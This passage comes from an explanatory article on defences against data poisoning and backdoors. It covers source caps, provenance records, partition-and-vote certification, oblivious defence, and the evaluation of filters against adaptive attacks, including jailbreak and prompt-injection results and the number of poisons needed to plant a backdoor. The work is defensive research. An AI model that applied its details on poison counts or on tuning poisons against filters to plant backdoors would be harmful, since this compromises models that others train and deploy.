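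Records of where each example came from (its provenance) let the developer enforce the cap. If one contributor's examples turn out to be poisoned, the developer can also use the records to remove everything else from that contributor and retrain. The developer can't tell from the records who is honest, and they help little with a public dataset already merged from unnamed sources. The cap and the records both work for language models of any size, since neither depends on the model.

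### Train on separate parts and vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation*, a 2020 paper by Levine and Feizi, turns a similar limit into a mathematical guarantee. The developer divides the training set into *k* non-overlapping parts and trains a separate classifier on each. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example, so adding a poison can't move any other example. The classifiers vote on every new input.

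Suppose nine classifiers judge a film review, and seven call it positive and two negative. One added poison affects only one part of the data, so it can change at most one vote. Two poisons can bring the result to 5–4, which is still positive. Three could bring it to 4–5. The answer is therefore safe against any two added poisons, whatever they contain. In general, if the winning label has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, an attacker who adds *r* poisons can't change the result as long as

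$$r<\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}.$$

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about this defence, including the rule that assigns examples to parts. Putting many poisons into one part still changes only one vote. The guarantee also covers examples that the attacker deletes. Altering an existing example counts as one deletion and one addition, so it can change two votes.

Splitting the data lowers accuracy because each classifier learns from only a fraction of it. On handwritten digits, which are easy to learn from a few examples, Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test answers against more than 500 added poisons. On CIFAR-10, they could guarantee half against only nine. The CIFAR-10 result used 50 classifiers, each trained on 1,000 images. Together they got about 70% of clean images right, while an ordinary model gets well over 90%.

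If the developer assigns whole sources, rather than single examples, to parts, each source can change only one vote, no matter how many poisons it supplies. In the example with nine classifiers, no two dishonest sources could then change the answer.

The method could work for language models that choose from a short list of answers. A developer could divide Alpaca into 50 parts of about 1,040 examples each and use LoRA to fine-tune 50 versions of one model with little compute, though all 50 would have to answer every question. Even a unanimous vote would guarantee safety against only 24 poisons. There would be no guarantee against 250, but each version would train on only about five of them if they were spread evenly. That might be too few to plant a backdoor, although Sun and colleagues often succeeded with ten poisons among 1,000 clean examples.

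Voting is harder to apply to free-form answers, because 50 unpoisoned models will rarely write the same sentence. The models could vote on one token at a time, but the guarantee would then have to hold at every token of a long answer. Voting also gives no protection when the whole dataset is poisoned, as in the main Phantom Transfer tests.

### Oblivious defence

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, remove backdoors from a finished model without detecting them. Their method relies on structure in the correct answers and needs no access to the model's weights. It works even for backdoors that cryptography makes undetectable.

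The simplest case is a task in which the right answer is a linear function *f* of the input. Then, for any *r*,

$$f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r).$$

Suppose someone sends a model an input *x* that contains a trigger. The defender picks a random *r*, asks the model for its answers to *x* + *r* and *r* instead of *x*, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If *r* varies widely enough, each of these inputs looks random on its own, and the trigger is no longer there. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is then wrong at most 2% of the time, and the defender can reduce this by repeating with new values of *r* and taking the most common result.

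Goldwasser and colleagues prove that oblivious defence works when the correct answers have suitable structure, which depends on the task rather than the model. As far as anyone knows, language lacks this structure. For example, the right answer to a medical question isn't the difference between the answers to two random questions. Oblivious defence therefore doesn't yet apply to language models. Of the other methods that limit harm without detection, source caps and records scale to language models easily, and voting scales to some tasks.

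### Test filters against attacks built for them

Published tests have often made defences look stronger than they were. Tramèr and colleagues broke defences whose designers had often tested them with adaptive attacks that optimized something other than what the defence checked, so the failure of those attacks was weak evidence that the defence worked.

Adaptive attacks have also broken defences for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, which are attacks through a model's input. The attack success rates originally reported were near zero for most of these defences, but most let through more than 90% of attacks tuned to them. Data filters may hold up somewhat better, because a poisoner has to train a model to find out whether a poison works, while an attacker who sends prompts learns the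 result at once. Slowing the poisoner down doesn't make the filter sound, though.

A convincing test of a data filter starts with an attacker who has the filter's code and optimizes poisons directly against its score. Diluting poisons with normal text, as Zhao and colleagues did, is a useful first step, but it lowers the score only indirectly. The people running the attack should also have a reason to want it to succeed, so it helps if they didn't design the filter.

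The test should then measure attack success on a model trained on the filtered data. The share of poisons removed can be very misleading. When Yang and colleagues trained image classifiers from scratch, a filter could have stopped the attack by removing a particular 8% or so of the poisons, but removing all the others would not have stopped it. Training a second model after removing the same number of examples at random would show whether the filter itself made the difference. A third model, trained with no filter, would show when filtering makes things worse.

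Researchers should compare filters at the same false positive rate, fixed in advance on clean data. Otherwise a filter can look better because it removes more data, both poisoned and clean. The rate should also hold on data from other sources, since a threshold set on short trivia questions may remove a large share of a clean dataset of poems.

Results should also report the resources the attacker needed. The 35% success rate in *Through the Stealth Lens*, for example, is more informative alongside the hours of computing that each passage took. For poisons, the relevant resources are the number of examples, separate sources and trial training runs. These requirements can fall quickly. An attacker who practises on a small model needs far less computing power than the developer, and one set of poisons in a popular public dataset can reach everyone who trains on it.
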